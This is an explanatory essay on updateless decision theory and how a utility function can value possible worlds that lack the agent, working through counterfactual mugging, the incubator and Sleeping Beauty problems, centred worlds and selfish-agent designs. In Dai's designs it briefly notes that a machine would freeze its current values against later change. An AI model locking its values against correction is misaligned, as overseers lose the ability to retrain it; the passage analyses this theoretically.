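# Utility functions over possible worlds in which the agent may not exist

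## What does a utility function over all a priori possible worlds have to cover?

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet. It judges the policy by how well it does across all the worlds that were possible before the agent observed anything. Most other theories let an agent first discard the worlds that its observations have ruled out. An updateless agent keeps those worlds even after observing that it exists, so it has to evaluate some worlds that don't contain it.

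Dai (2009) gave the first version of the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. To use the theory, an agent needs a utility function, which assigns each world a number for how good it would be. This is fairly easy in principle for someone who only wants fewer people to go hungry, since hunger is just as bad in a world they never lived in. It is much less clear how good a world is by a person's selfish values when that person isn't in it.

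### Worlds, policies and utilities

A possible world is a complete way things could be. The examples mention only the details that matter, so "the heads world" means a world in which a certain coin lands heads. A prior is the probability distribution over worlds that an agent starts from before it takes account of any evidence, including the fact that it exists. An a priori possible world is any world with positive probability under that prior.

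An outcome is what happens in a given world if the agent follows a given policy. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its outcomes across the worlds, weighted by the worlds' prior probabilities.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. If we multiply a utility function by a positive number a and add a constant b, a policy with expected utility E now has expected utility aE + b. This applies to every policy, so the best one is still the best. But a and b have to be the same in every world. Doubling the utilities only in the heads worlds can change which policy is best.

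A utility function over many worlds must rank the outcomes within each world and fix how large a gain in one world makes up for a given loss in another. People usually have firm views about the rankings, but the trade-offs between worlds are easy to overlook because someone who discards all worlds but one never has to think about them.

### Choosing without updating

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega explains all this to you and says that the coin landed tails. You must then decide whether to pay.

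An agent who updates drops the heads world, because the coin did not land heads. In the one world left, paying costs $100 and brings nothing back, so the agent refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies from before the toss, with money standing in for utility:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refuse if asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0.

It therefore pays. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent would refuse under two rival theories, causal decision theory, on which only an act's effects count, and evidential decision theory, on which an act counts for what it would be evidence of.

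Someone who knew about the deal in advance could commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you turn Omega down. He then rules this out, since you hear of the game only after the toss. He leaves it as an open question for his readers whether you should still act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act. The argument for paying is that, before the toss, anyone would want to be a person who pays. The argument against it is that the toss is over and the $10,000 is available only in another possible world.

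A commenter under the post raised a different worry, that there might also be a second predictor who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's stakes, and with probability p of meeting this second predictor instead of Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy as long as p is below about 0.33. This shows how much the updateless answer depends on the prior, including the part that covers worlds the agent will never see, though it doesn't refute that answer.

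A simple formal version of the theory has six ingredients:

- a set of possible worlds
- a prior probability for each world
- a set of situations, where a situation is everything the agent perceives and remembers when it has to choose
- for each situation, the actions open to the agent
- an outcome function o, which takes a world w and a policy π and returns what happens in w if the agent follows π
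- a utility function u on outcomes

The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π)),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. In the counterfactual mugging there are two worlds with probability ½ each, and only one situation, the one in which Omega asks for the money. That situation has two actions, so there are two policies. The heads world contains no moment of choice at all. The policy still makes a difference there, because Omega's prediction depends on it and the outcome function takes this into account.

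This list doesn't include which situations the agent actually lives through, and no step removes a world. The worlds and their probabilities are fixed before the agent makes any choice, as if every coin had already been tossed. A policy can change what happens in a world, possibly including who comes to exist there, but it can't change the world's prior probability. Since u applies to outcomes, an outcome has to specify everything the agent cares about, including whether the agent exists, if that matters to it.

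Dai's original version is more general. He models each way the universe might be as a computer program, and the agent as a subroutine that some of these programs call. The agent's utility function is defined on whole lists of histories, one for each program. It splits into a probability for each program and a separate utility for each history only if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. The six-part version assumes this split.

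In the same post, Dai explains why updateless agents act normally most of the time. If a program never calls the agent with its present input, and nothing in that program depends on the agent's answer, then its history is the same whatever the agent does, so it adds the same utility to every option and doesn't affect the choice. In one of his examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent never updates explicitly, yet its best policy is to answer each time with the share of red among the remaining balls, which is also what ordinary updating gives. The two methods differ only when a choice in one world affects what happens in a world that the agent's observations exclude.

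Dai also programmed the counterfactual mugging, but swapped heads and tails and started the agent with $100 in its account. Paying is then worth $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. Because the agent has the extra $100 in every world, both figures are $100 higher than Nesov's and the gap between them is still $4,950.

### The incubator

In the counterfactual mugging, the same person exists whichever way the coin lands. This isn't true in the incubator problem, which comes from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Beluga turned the incubator problem into a betting problem in the LessWrong post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014).

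In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. (Bostrom reverses the labels.) Each person wakes in an identical closed cell and cannot tell whether anyone else exists. Each can buy a ticket at price x that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Utility is proportional to dollars. What is the highest price a person should accept?

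In the tails world there are two buyers, so the calculation needs an assumption about how their choices relate. Their decisions are linked, meaning that either both buy or neither does, because they have the same information and reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare such reasoners to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too.

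The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because she reasons that her choice can't affect her twin's and that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. Someone who takes into account the link between the twins' choices sees only two possible results, both cooperating or both defecting, and cooperates.

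In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) defines a linking more broadly, as any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. He notes that identical agents can't escape the linking by tossing a mental coin, since both would settle on the same probability of buying. In the incubator, agents in different worlds are also linked. The person in the heads world has the same evidence as the two in the tails world, so the same policy applies to all three.

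Now suppose everyone in the incubator is a total utilitarian, who values a world by the sum of what all its people get. If the policy is to buy, the heads world contains one person who has lost x. The tails world contains two people who have each gained 1 − x. The expected utility of buying is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x.

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3, so a total utilitarian should pay up to about 67 cents. An average utilitarian values a world by what its people get on average. The heads world is still worth −x, but the tails world is now worth 1 − x, which gives

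½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and a highest price of 1/2. At 60 cents, then, buying is worth +0.10 to the total utilitarian and −0.10 to the average utilitarian.

The two agree about what is better within each world. Both prefer that the ticket go unsold in the heads world and that every ticket be sold in the tails world. They disagree only about how much weight to give the tails world relative to the heads world. Their relative weights differ by a factor of two, and that difference alone moves the price from 1/2 to 2/3.

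The average utilitarian's price also depends on how many other people exist. Armstrong considers a case where n other people exist whatever the coin does, and the average includes them. The loss in the heads world is then x/(1 + n) and the gain in the tails world is 2(1 − x)/(2 + n). Setting the two equal gives a highest price of 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). That is 1/2 when n is zero, about 0.57 when n is one, and about 0.65 when n is ten, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows. A utility function over worlds therefore also has to specify whose welfare enters the sum or the average, including whether bystanders count.

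### Probabilities from one's own existence

An older approach to the problem is to ask how probable tails is, given that you find yourself in a cell. Two rules give competing answers.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in the actual world. Bostrom motivates it with a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. In the incubator, both worlds contain at least one observer, so finding that you exist rules out neither, and under SSA the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

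The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours worlds with more observers like you. In Armstrong's wording, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who might exist, for all you know. The incubator has three such possible observers, one under heads and two under tails, with equal weight, so the probability of tails is 2/3. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) gives a version that starts from a particular person, whose existence supports the hypotheses that made it more likely. Suppose the machine has designs for two people and makes both on tails, but only one, chosen at random, on heads. Each person is then certain to exist under tails and has an even chance under heads, so Bayes' theorem again gives 2/3 for tails.

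The two answers match the two utilitarian prices. Both prices were calculated using only the coin's probability of ½, so the match doesn't show that the total utilitarian believes SIA or that the average utilitarian believes SSA. Armstrong bases his approach on this. He uses only probabilities that an outsider would accept and explains the remaining differences by the agent's values. He also points out that adding bystanders raises the average utilitarian's price, much as enlarging the reference class (the group you count yourself as a random pick from) moves SSA's answers towards SIA's.

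Probabilities of this kind would not settle the price anyway, as the closely related Sleeping Beauty problem shows. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Suppose she can buy the same ticket on tails at each waking, and gives tails a probability of 1/2. If she believes she will choose the same way on both days, she counts two tickets in the tails case and pays up to 2/3. If she treats the two choices as independent, she pays only up to 1/2. So her betting odds depend on her decision theory as well as her credence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this point to defend the answer of 1/2 against the charge that it leads Beauty into losing bets, so the right probability is still disputed. Armstrong adds that an evidential decision theorist with SSA generally acts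 just like a causal decision theorist with SIA, in which case nobody could tell from Beauty's bets which pair she holds.

### The missing person

The utilitarian calculations never needed to mention who was in the cells. Armstrong's paper has a version that does. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and let the machine choose between them at random when the coin lands heads. There are now three worlds:

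| World | Prior probability | Total utility | Average utility | What Snow White gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x | ? |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | −x | −x | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 2(1 − x) | 1 − x | 1 − x |

Splitting the heads world in two doesn't change the utilitarian prices. Both kinds of utilitarian can assign a utility to every row, because they can take a sum or an average over whoever exists. If Snow White is selfish, the first row is a problem because she doesn't exist there, so she neither loses x nor keeps it. The formula for expected utility sums over all the worlds, so that row still needs a value. Writers on the problem disagree about what a selfish person should pay partly because they choose different values for it. Ignoring the worlds she is missing from also amounts to choosing a value, the same one for each such world.

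In the counterfactual mugging, one could have looked for the number by asking what the agent would have wanted before the toss. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe the general form of this test in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. It looks for the policy that the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, which may be hypothetical. They add in a footnote that, for a causal decision theorist, the result can depend on which point is chosen. If a predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a commitment made after birth cannot influence the prediction.

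In the incubator problem, the agent has no earlier point in her life at which she could commit to a price. Beluga calls it meaningless to ask what price one should have committed to, because whether there is anyone to ask depends on the coin. Sleeping Beauty, by contrast, can think about her later wakings on Sunday and settle on a price for them then. Armstrong extends the Sunday answer to the incubator by adding the principle that agents who face identical choices with identical consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however their problem came about. The people in the cells may then reason as if some earlier person had existed and the machine had copied her. This principle is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the consistency of one agent over time.

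Beluga's own substitute is a benevolent creator. In this version, the part of the machine that makes people shares their goals and can build a maximum price into them before the toss. It would build in 2/3 for total utilitarians and 1/2 for average utilitarians, the same prices as before. This works because all utilitarians of one kind want the same thing, so the creator can share their goal. It doesn't work for selfish people, because in the tails world Beauty and Snow White each want the money for themselves, and no creator can share both aims. A creator who took only Snow White's side would still have to decide what the first row of the table is worth to her.

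## How can a preference about oneself be written as a function of worlds?

Snow White's missing number is a problem only because she cares about what she herself gets. A utility function is impersonal if it never refers to the agent that holds it. We can calculate its value from a complete description of a world, whether or not the agent appears in that description. Both utilitarian functions are impersonal, though the average is undefined in a world with no people. An indexical utility function refers to the agent as "me".

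### The glider maximizer

Kosoy worked out an impersonal utility function for a very wide range of worlds in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post. The example starts in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of cells that travels across the grid, and the glider maximizer is an agent that lives on the grid and wants gliders to exist. Its utility is the sum over all times t of βᵗ times the number of gliders in V at time t, where V is the region the agent can influence and β is a constant between 0 and 1. Later gliders therefore count for less, and the sum stays finite. With β = ½, a glider that is in V from t = 0 onwards contributes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

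An agent with this function assumes that it lives in a Game of Life. To remove this assumption, Kosoy represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and picks a code that translates each sequence into a history of the cells in V. Many of these histories break the rules of the game. The new utility function counts gliders only among the cells that obey the rules, and subtracts a penalty for the cells that don't.

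Every sequence now has a utility. Even a universe like ours can matter to the agent if someone in it runs the Game of Life on a computer. A program could simulate our universe, read the cells off that computer and print them as a sequence with gliders in it. Kosoy's prior gives more weight to sequences that short programs can print, so this sequence would get a reasonable share of the weight.

In the first version, V was the region around the agent, so the definition still referred to the agent. In the final version, V is only the grid onto which the code maps each sequence, and it doesn't need to contain an agent. The utility function can therefore assign a number to a world in which no glider maximizer ever existed, in the same way as for any other world.

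The weak point is the choice of code. A reader objected that a silly enough code would make the agent value something silly. Kosoy replied that switching codes changes the weight of a sequence by a limited factor, roughly 2ᴷ, where K is the complexity of translating one code into the other. The prior is already arbitrary in the same way, since it depends on a choice of programming language. The reader pointed out that evidence gradually corrects a badly chosen prior but not a badly chosen utility function. That seems right to me, but the difficulty is about recognising gliders and would arise even if the agent existed in every world.

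Kosoy expects a good description of human preferences to have a similar form, with people and their emotions in place of cells and gliders. That form would cover a desire for people to flourish but not, by itself, a desire to flourish oneself.

### Who one is within a world

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that a person can know everything about what the world is like and still not know who he is in it. In his example, two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know which world they are in, but neither knows which god he is. If one found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, though it wouldn't rule out any possible world.

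Lewis makes the same point about desire. Suppose both gods want their world to be exactly as it is, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them started wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but his ranking of worlds would stay the same.

Lewis argues that it doesn't help to split the gods' world into two worlds that are exactly alike except that the gods have swapped places. Philosophers called haecceitists think that worlds can differ in this way, and Lewis grants this for the sake of argument. But a god who knows which of the two worlds is his still doesn't know which of its two mountains he is on.

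This kind of ignorance affects decisions too. Lewis adapts a case from the philosopher John Perry, in which a man with amnesia is lost in a library. The man knows that there are two such amnesiacs, one at Stanford, where the way out is down, and one in Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He doesn't know which of them he is. What he wants is to get out himself:

| World | If he is the Stanford amnesiac | If he is the Widener amnesiac |
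|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad |
| Stanford goes down, Widener goes up | Good | Good |
| Stanford goes up, Widener goes down | Bad | Bad |
| Both go up | Bad | Good |

In the first and last rows, the same world is good for one man and bad for the other. A function that takes only the world as its input can't give both answers.

Lewis's solution is to evaluate a world together with a marked individual in it, a pair that philosophers call a centred world. Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, explains this with a metaphor from Lewis, in which a possible world is like a map and a centred world is like a map with an arrow that reads "you are here". According to Lewis, probabilities and utilities then attach to these pairs, and the rest of decision theory hardly changes.

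This isn't enough for the incubator. Its three worlds give four centred worlds, because either Beauty or Snow White can be the centre of the tails world. In the heads world without Snow White, only Beauty can be the centre. The utility of that centred world measures how good it would be to be Beauty there, but Snow White needs to know how good it is, by her own selfish standards, that Beauty is there and she isn't. A world with no people has no possible centre.

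### Wanting never to have existed

Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, raised this gap as an objection to Lewis. Some people wish that they had never been born. On Lewis's account, the content of a desire is the set of possible individuals who have the property that the desirer wants. No possible individual is missing from its own world, so for this wish the set is empty. The wish then looks like a wish for something impossible, although many possible worlds do not contain the person who has it. Centred worlds can handle the different wish to stop existing, since someone who dies early still exists in that world for a time and can be marked as its centre.

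Nolan thinks more ordinary desires raise the same problem. He would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than been tortured to death six months before his conception. Many people would also want the Axis powers to lose the Second World War even if that meant they themselves were never born. Lewis has to read this as a desire to live in a world where the Axis loses. Lewis had compared a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. Nolan objects that a real crusader wants there to be no misery, whether or not she is there to see it.

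For the crusader, the utility of a world is minus the amount of avoidable misery in it. A "cosmic snob", who only minds sharing a world with misery, has the indexicalised version of this function, which gives the same number if she exists in that world and zero if she doesn't. The two women assign the same utility to every world that contains them, so one could never tell them apart by asking only about those worlds.

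A defender of Lewis could reply that this makes no practical difference, because anyone making a decision knows that she exists, so only her preferences among worlds that contain her can matter. Nolan answers with strange cases in which preferences about worlds without the agent do matter. Someone who wishes he had never existed might pay a charlatan who claims to have a time machine. A humanitarian who hallucinates that God will reward her for agreeing to be erased from history will care a great deal whether the reward is universal happiness or an Axis victory. Nolan concedes that these people may be irrational.

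With an updateless agent, we don't need strange cases. Snow White's policy is also Beauty's policy, so it affects what happens in the world where only Beauty exists. If Snow White cares about what everyone gets, Beauty's loss of x in that world counts against buying the ticket. If she cares about people's money only in worlds where she exists, that loss doesn't count. The defender's reply therefore works only for agents that update.

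The prior also removes a technical worry that Nolan discusses in a footnote. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a proposition has no defined desirability if the agent gives it probability zero. People are presumably certain that they exist, so the proposition that they don't exist would have no defined desirability. Nolan thinks the theory is easy to repair, but an updateless agent doesn't need the repair, because it uses probabilities from before it took its own existence into account.

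### Replies to Nolan

Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, defends Lewis by changing the test for whether a world satisfies a desire. The natural test is whether the person has the desired property in that world, but nobody can have a property in a world they are missing from. Turner borrows the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between what is true *in* a world and what is true *at* it. A claim is true at a world if, judged from outside, it describes that world correctly. Nolan's character Sadsack wants most of all not to exist. "Sadsack does not exist" is true at every world without Sadsack, even though he isn't there to think it.

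Turner writes the desire as a sentence with a gap for the person, such as "x does not exist", fills in the gap, and checks from outside a world whether the sentence is true of it. "There is world peace" has no gap, so the result is the same for everyone.

Selfish utility can have the same structure. Let G(i, w) be how well things go for individual i in world w. Everyone can share G, and setting i to Snow White gives a function of worlds alone. Her nonexistence in a world is then one more fact about that world. But Turner's test gives only yes-or-no answers, which don't determine what number to assign to the world with only Beauty.

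Schwarz, in *Centering and self-ascription*, stays closer to Lewis. He points out that worlds without him still contain plants, rocks and regions of space. These all have the property of being in a world where he was never born, so that property can be the content of his wish. Nolan had already rejected a similar idea, arguing that it turns the wish into a wish to be something one couldn't possibly be. Schwarz replies that this follows only if we read the content as "that I am such-and-such", and he thinks we shouldn't.

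A commenter called Clas objected that Schwarz's property seems to capture the wish that a certain man had never existed, which other people could share, but not the first-personal wish. Clas suggested allowing centred worlds with an empty centre instead. Schwarz answered that he wasn't sure what would count as evidence that someone had a truly first-personal desire not to exist.

An empty centre is convenient for a utility function, whoever is right about the psychology. For each world without Snow White, we add an entry that consists of the world and the fact that she is nobody in it. The question mark in her table belongs in that entry, but we still don't know what utility should replace it.

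Some wishes of this kind may be incoherent. In an earlier post, *Desiring to undo one's existence*, Schwarz accepts that he could wish to do something that would make it true that he had never existed, but it seems incoherent to him to wish to remove his whole point of view, including whoever did the removing. He concludes that one can perhaps want the world to be a certain way even when it would be incoherent to want to make it that way. This isn't a problem for defining a utility function, which only has to rank outcomes.

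### Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, another LessWrong post, Dai asked how one could program an agent to be selfish. He found three ways to do it, all with drawbacks.

One way is to define utility over the agent's perceptions. AIXI, an idealised model of a generally intelligent agent, assigns utility to the stream of inputs it receives. A world without the agent contains no such stream, so the function has nothing to evaluate. The agent never encounters this gap, because it drops any hypothesis that conflicts with what it has perceived.

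Dai says AIXI refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging for the same reason. Some readers doubted that one can describe the mugging to AIXI, so he offered a simplified agent that considers only two environments, heads and tails, with probability ½ each. Once this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it drops the heads environment and refuses to pay.

Dai also gave an example without a predictor. You are about to be copied, and one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If you have an even chance of becoming either, then before the copying you expect ½ a unit from the selfish choice and 1 unit from the generous one, so you want the chooser to be generous. But the chooser, if it has the same kind of values, will take the one unit for itself. An agent like this would therefore want to turn itself into a different kind of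 agent before it is copied.

Another way is to give the agent, when it is created, a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent. To evaluate a world, we look for whoever fits the description and see how they are doing. If nobody fits, the function returns whatever value its designer chose for that case. This agent can pay the mugger, because it still cares about the person described in worlds that its observations rule out. Dai objects that this can't explain human selfishness, since people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The incubator raises another problem, because if Beauty and Snow White are exact duplicates in identical cells, a description of one fits the other just as well.

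In Dai's remaining design, the agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. How it values a world without itself therefore depends on who else is there. When Snow White wakes up in her cell, she has seen exactly what Beauty would see, so she still cares about Beauty in the world where Beauty is alone. If she adds up what everyone she cares about gets, she will pay up to 2/3 for the ticket, like a total utilitarian. She becomes selfish in the usual sense only when she learns something that Beauty wouldn't, such as her own name. From then on, she cares about no one in a world where nobody has learned the same thing.

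This agent refuses to pay the mugger too. Once Omega has announced tails, the agent no longer cares about the version of itself that would get the $10,000, because that version never heard the announcement. Before the toss, the agent would want to prevent its values from changing in this way. A machine of this type would freeze its current values, which would give it a fixed utility function. Dai notes that a person might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and go back to the values she had before. If she went back to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Dai doesn't say which reaction is correct.

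### Pointing instead of describing

A commenter on Dai's post answered the complaint about newborn brains by arguing that a person doesn't need a description of herself if she can point to herself, as in "whoever this is". The commenter compared this to a file offset, a number stored in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data without describing it. The number leads to the right data because it is on the right computer. It still works if someone moves the whole computer, but it leads to different data if someone copies it to another one.

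The reply explains well how people can be selfish, because a person's brain is always in the same place as the person. But a function over all a priori possible worlds also has to apply to worlds where that isn't so. It is unclear what "whoever this is" refers to in the world where Snow White doesn't exist.

One option is to work out whom "whoever this is" refers to separately in each world. In the world with only Beauty, the phrase refers to Beauty, because only she could be thinking it. Snow White would then count Beauty's loss as her own, which is not what a selfish person wants. In an empty world, nobody is there to think the phrase, so it refers to no one.

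The other option is to follow the pointer once, where Snow White actually is, and then put Snow White into G(i, w) for every world w. In the world with only Beauty, Snow White is absent. This correctly identifies who is missing, but it presupposes some way to tell which individual in another world, if any, counts as her. It also can't be done from a standpoint before anyone exists, since the pointer can't pick anyone out until it has a location. So an updateless agent of this kind has to use the fact that it is Snow White to settle what it values, even though it doesn't use that fact to discard any worlds.

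Lewis describes a proposal of Perry's on which a belief about oneself has two objects. One is a rule that takes whoever holds the belief and returns that person paired with a property. The other is the resulting pair. A madman who believes he is David Hume, as Hume himself did, shares the rule with Hume, but their pairs are different, and only Hume's is true. Lewis expects the same treatment to work for desires.

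Beauty and Snow White likewise share a rule, which is to value the money that "I" get. When each of them applies it to herself, they end up with different utility functions to maximise, even though their decisions are linked. If Beauty had her own column in the earlier table, its question mark would be in the row where only Snow White exists.

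## When may one agent follow a decision worked out for another?

Beauty and Snow White always make the same choice, but each wants the money for herself, and it is unclear how either should value the world she is missing from. They could avoid this problem by copying the answer of someone whose case is easier. In 2014, LessWrong users argued about what selfish people in the incubator should pay, and both sides copied an answer this way. Armstrong gave selfish people the average utilitarian's price of 1/2, while Beluga gave them the 2/3 that an imaginary gnome would recommend. The argument soon turned to when one agent may use another's answer.

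### Armstrong's equivalence

*Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) derives the utilitarian prices from principles of consistency. The main one is that if copies of an agent have the same knowledge and the same preferences, none of them would give up anything of value to change another's decision. Selfish copies have different preferences, since each wants the money for herself, so this principle doesn't apply to them.

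He therefore added an axiom, which he called isomorphic decisions. It applies to two situations that have the same possible decisions and probabilities, and in which every deciding agent gets the same utility from each decision. If all the agents know this, they should decide the same way in both.

A selfish person who buys the ticket for x ends up with −x if the coin landed heads and 1 − x if it landed tails. An average utilitarian assigns those same utilities to the two worlds, and refusing is worth zero to either of them. Average utilitarians should pay up to 1/2, so by the axiom selfish people should too.

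The axiom covers only agents who are there to decide, so it leaves out how much Snow White values the world with only Beauty. That value may depend on whether Snow White is selfish or an average utilitarian.

### The gnome in the cell

Beluga asked readers to imagine that each of the two cells already contains a gnome before the coin toss. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her on the price. The gnome exists whichever way the coin lands, so it can use ordinary probability theory without any special rule for reasoning from its own existence.

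If the coin lands tails, the gnome is certain to see a person. If it lands heads, the machine fills one of the cells at random, so the gnome has an even chance of seeing one. Once it sees a person, Bayes' theorem gives tails a probability of

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

If the person is selfish, buying is worth ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅔ − x, so the gnome advises her to pay up to ⅔. Beluga saw no reason for her to ignore this advice.

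However, the same method gives the wrong answers for utilitarians. If the gnome assigns tails a probability of 2/3, it calculates that buying is worth ⅔ − x to an average utilitarian and ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x = 4/3 − (5/3)x to a total utilitarian. It would advise them to pay up to 2/3 and 4/5 respectively, but the prices we worked out from the coin's prior probability were 1/2 and 2/3.

Beluga kept the earlier utilitarian prices and compared what the gnomes could want before the toss in each case. A gnome can be a total or average utilitarian before there are any people, because it doesn't need to know who will appear. It can't yet care about the particular selfish person in its cell, because there is a 1/4 probability that nobody will appear there.

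Armstrong objected that adding agents to a problem of this kind may change the problem, and he was most suspicious of the gnome whose cell stays empty. He also disliked a gnome acting on values it would only acquire later. Beluga could easily fix this second problem. If nobody can leave the cells and only the tickets change how much money is in them, each gnome can care about the money in its own cell from the start. The gnome then never changes its goals, and it still recommends 2/3 to a selfish person.

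To test the first point, Armstrong replaced the gnomes with an extra human. In this version the machine always creates two people, but if the coin lands heads, any deal that the second person makes is void. An average utilitarian now counts the heads world as −x/2, because one person loses x and the other loses nothing. Buying is worth

½ × (−x/2) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and the price rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Armstrong took this as a sign that the fixed number of gnomes had distorted the original problem. Beluga replied that a second human changes the population that an average utilitarian averages over, while the gnomes were never part of that population. This seems a good reply. Armstrong's example does show something else, though. A selfish person who doesn't know whether her deal counts would also value buying at ½ − ¾x, so his equivalence between selfish people and average utilitarians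 holds when the same number of people exist in every world.

### Five utility functions and three worlds

Another LessWrong user, lackofcheese, made progress by writing down exactly what each agent values in each world. Call the cells B and C, and let $B and $C be the money that people in each cell have gained or lost, with zero for an empty cell. We take the side of the person or gnome in cell B. The three basic functions are

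- total utilitarian: T = $B + $C
- average utilitarian: A = ($B + $C) / (number of people)
- selfish: S = $B.

Two operators turn any utility function F into a new one. The operator I, for indexicalisation, keeps only the worlds where the agent exists:

IF(w) = F(w) if the agent exists in w, and 0 if not.

The operator J keeps only the worlds where the agent doesn't exist:

JF(w) = 0 if the agent exists in w, and F(w) if not.

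The two sum to the original function, so F = IF + JF. Like the cosmic snob, someone with the utility function IT cares about everyone's money, but only in worlds that contain her.

Selfish utility is already zero in worlds where the agent has no money to gain or lose, so IS = S and JS = 0. This assumes that whoever occupies cell B is the same person whether the coin lands heads or tails, which some selfish people would deny.

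The next table gives the utility of the policy of buying. Refusing is worth zero in every world.

| World | Prior probability | T | A | S | IT | IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, a person in each cell | ½ | 2(1 − x) | 1 − x | 1 − x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − x |
| Heads, a person in B only | ¼ | −x | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, a person in C only | ¼ | −x | −x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected utility of buying** | | 1 − 1.5x | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − 0.75x | 1 − 1.25x | 0.5 − 0.75x |
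| **Highest price** | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 |

For IT, for example, the expected utility is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 = 1 − 1.25x,

which is positive as long as x is below 4/5.

The columns for S and IA are the same, so in this problem a selfish person has the same preferences as an average utilitarian who stops caring about worlds without her. Armstrong was therefore right that selfish people and average utilitarians assign the same utilities in every world where they exist. The difference between 1/2 and 2/3 comes entirely from the last of the three worlds, where the average utilitarian still counts the other person's loss.

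The gnome's strange recommendations to utilitarians, 4/5 and 2/3, are the correct prices for IT and IA. This is because a gnome that adopts the goals of whoever appears, and cares about nothing if nobody appears, has an indexicalised utility function whether or not the person it advises has one. lackofcheese called this a submissive gnome. A "pre-emptively submissive" gnome adopts the goals that a person in its cell would have had, even if nobody appears. When it advises total utilitarians, its utility function is T, and it recommends 2/3.

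The two kinds of gnome are equivalent for selfish people, because IS = S. This is why the original gnome gave good advice to selfish people but bad advice to utilitarians.

### The coincidence condition

Suppose the ticket costs 75 cents. Under T, buying has an expected utility of 1 − 1.125 = −0.125, so a total utilitarian should refuse. Under IT, it has an expected utility of 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625, so someone with that function should buy. Yet T and IT assign the same utility to every outcome in which cell B is occupied. The expected utilities differ by ¼ × 0.75 = 0.1875 because T includes the 75 cents that the person in C loses when B is empty, which has probability ¼, and IT does not.

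This means that a person can't safely follow someone else's decision just because they would agree about every world that she might actually be living in. lackofcheese gave two conditions that are enough:

1. The two agents' utility functions coincide over every a priori possible world whose outcome depends on the decision they share.
2. The person has no extra information that the other agent lacks.

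The first is the coincidence condition. The second stops the person from following advice she has reason to think is out of date. The second condition holds in the gnome example because the gnome sees that there is a person in the cell before it gives its advice.

Another commenter argued that the gnome's advice must also apply to the human because, when they choose, both face the same options with the same probabilities of the same payoffs. lackofcheese answered that their preferences must also match in worlds that have been ruled out by then, and cited the comparison between T and IT as an example. The commenter accepted this and explained that the total utilitarian case is different because each gnome's payoff depends on what the other gnome recommends.

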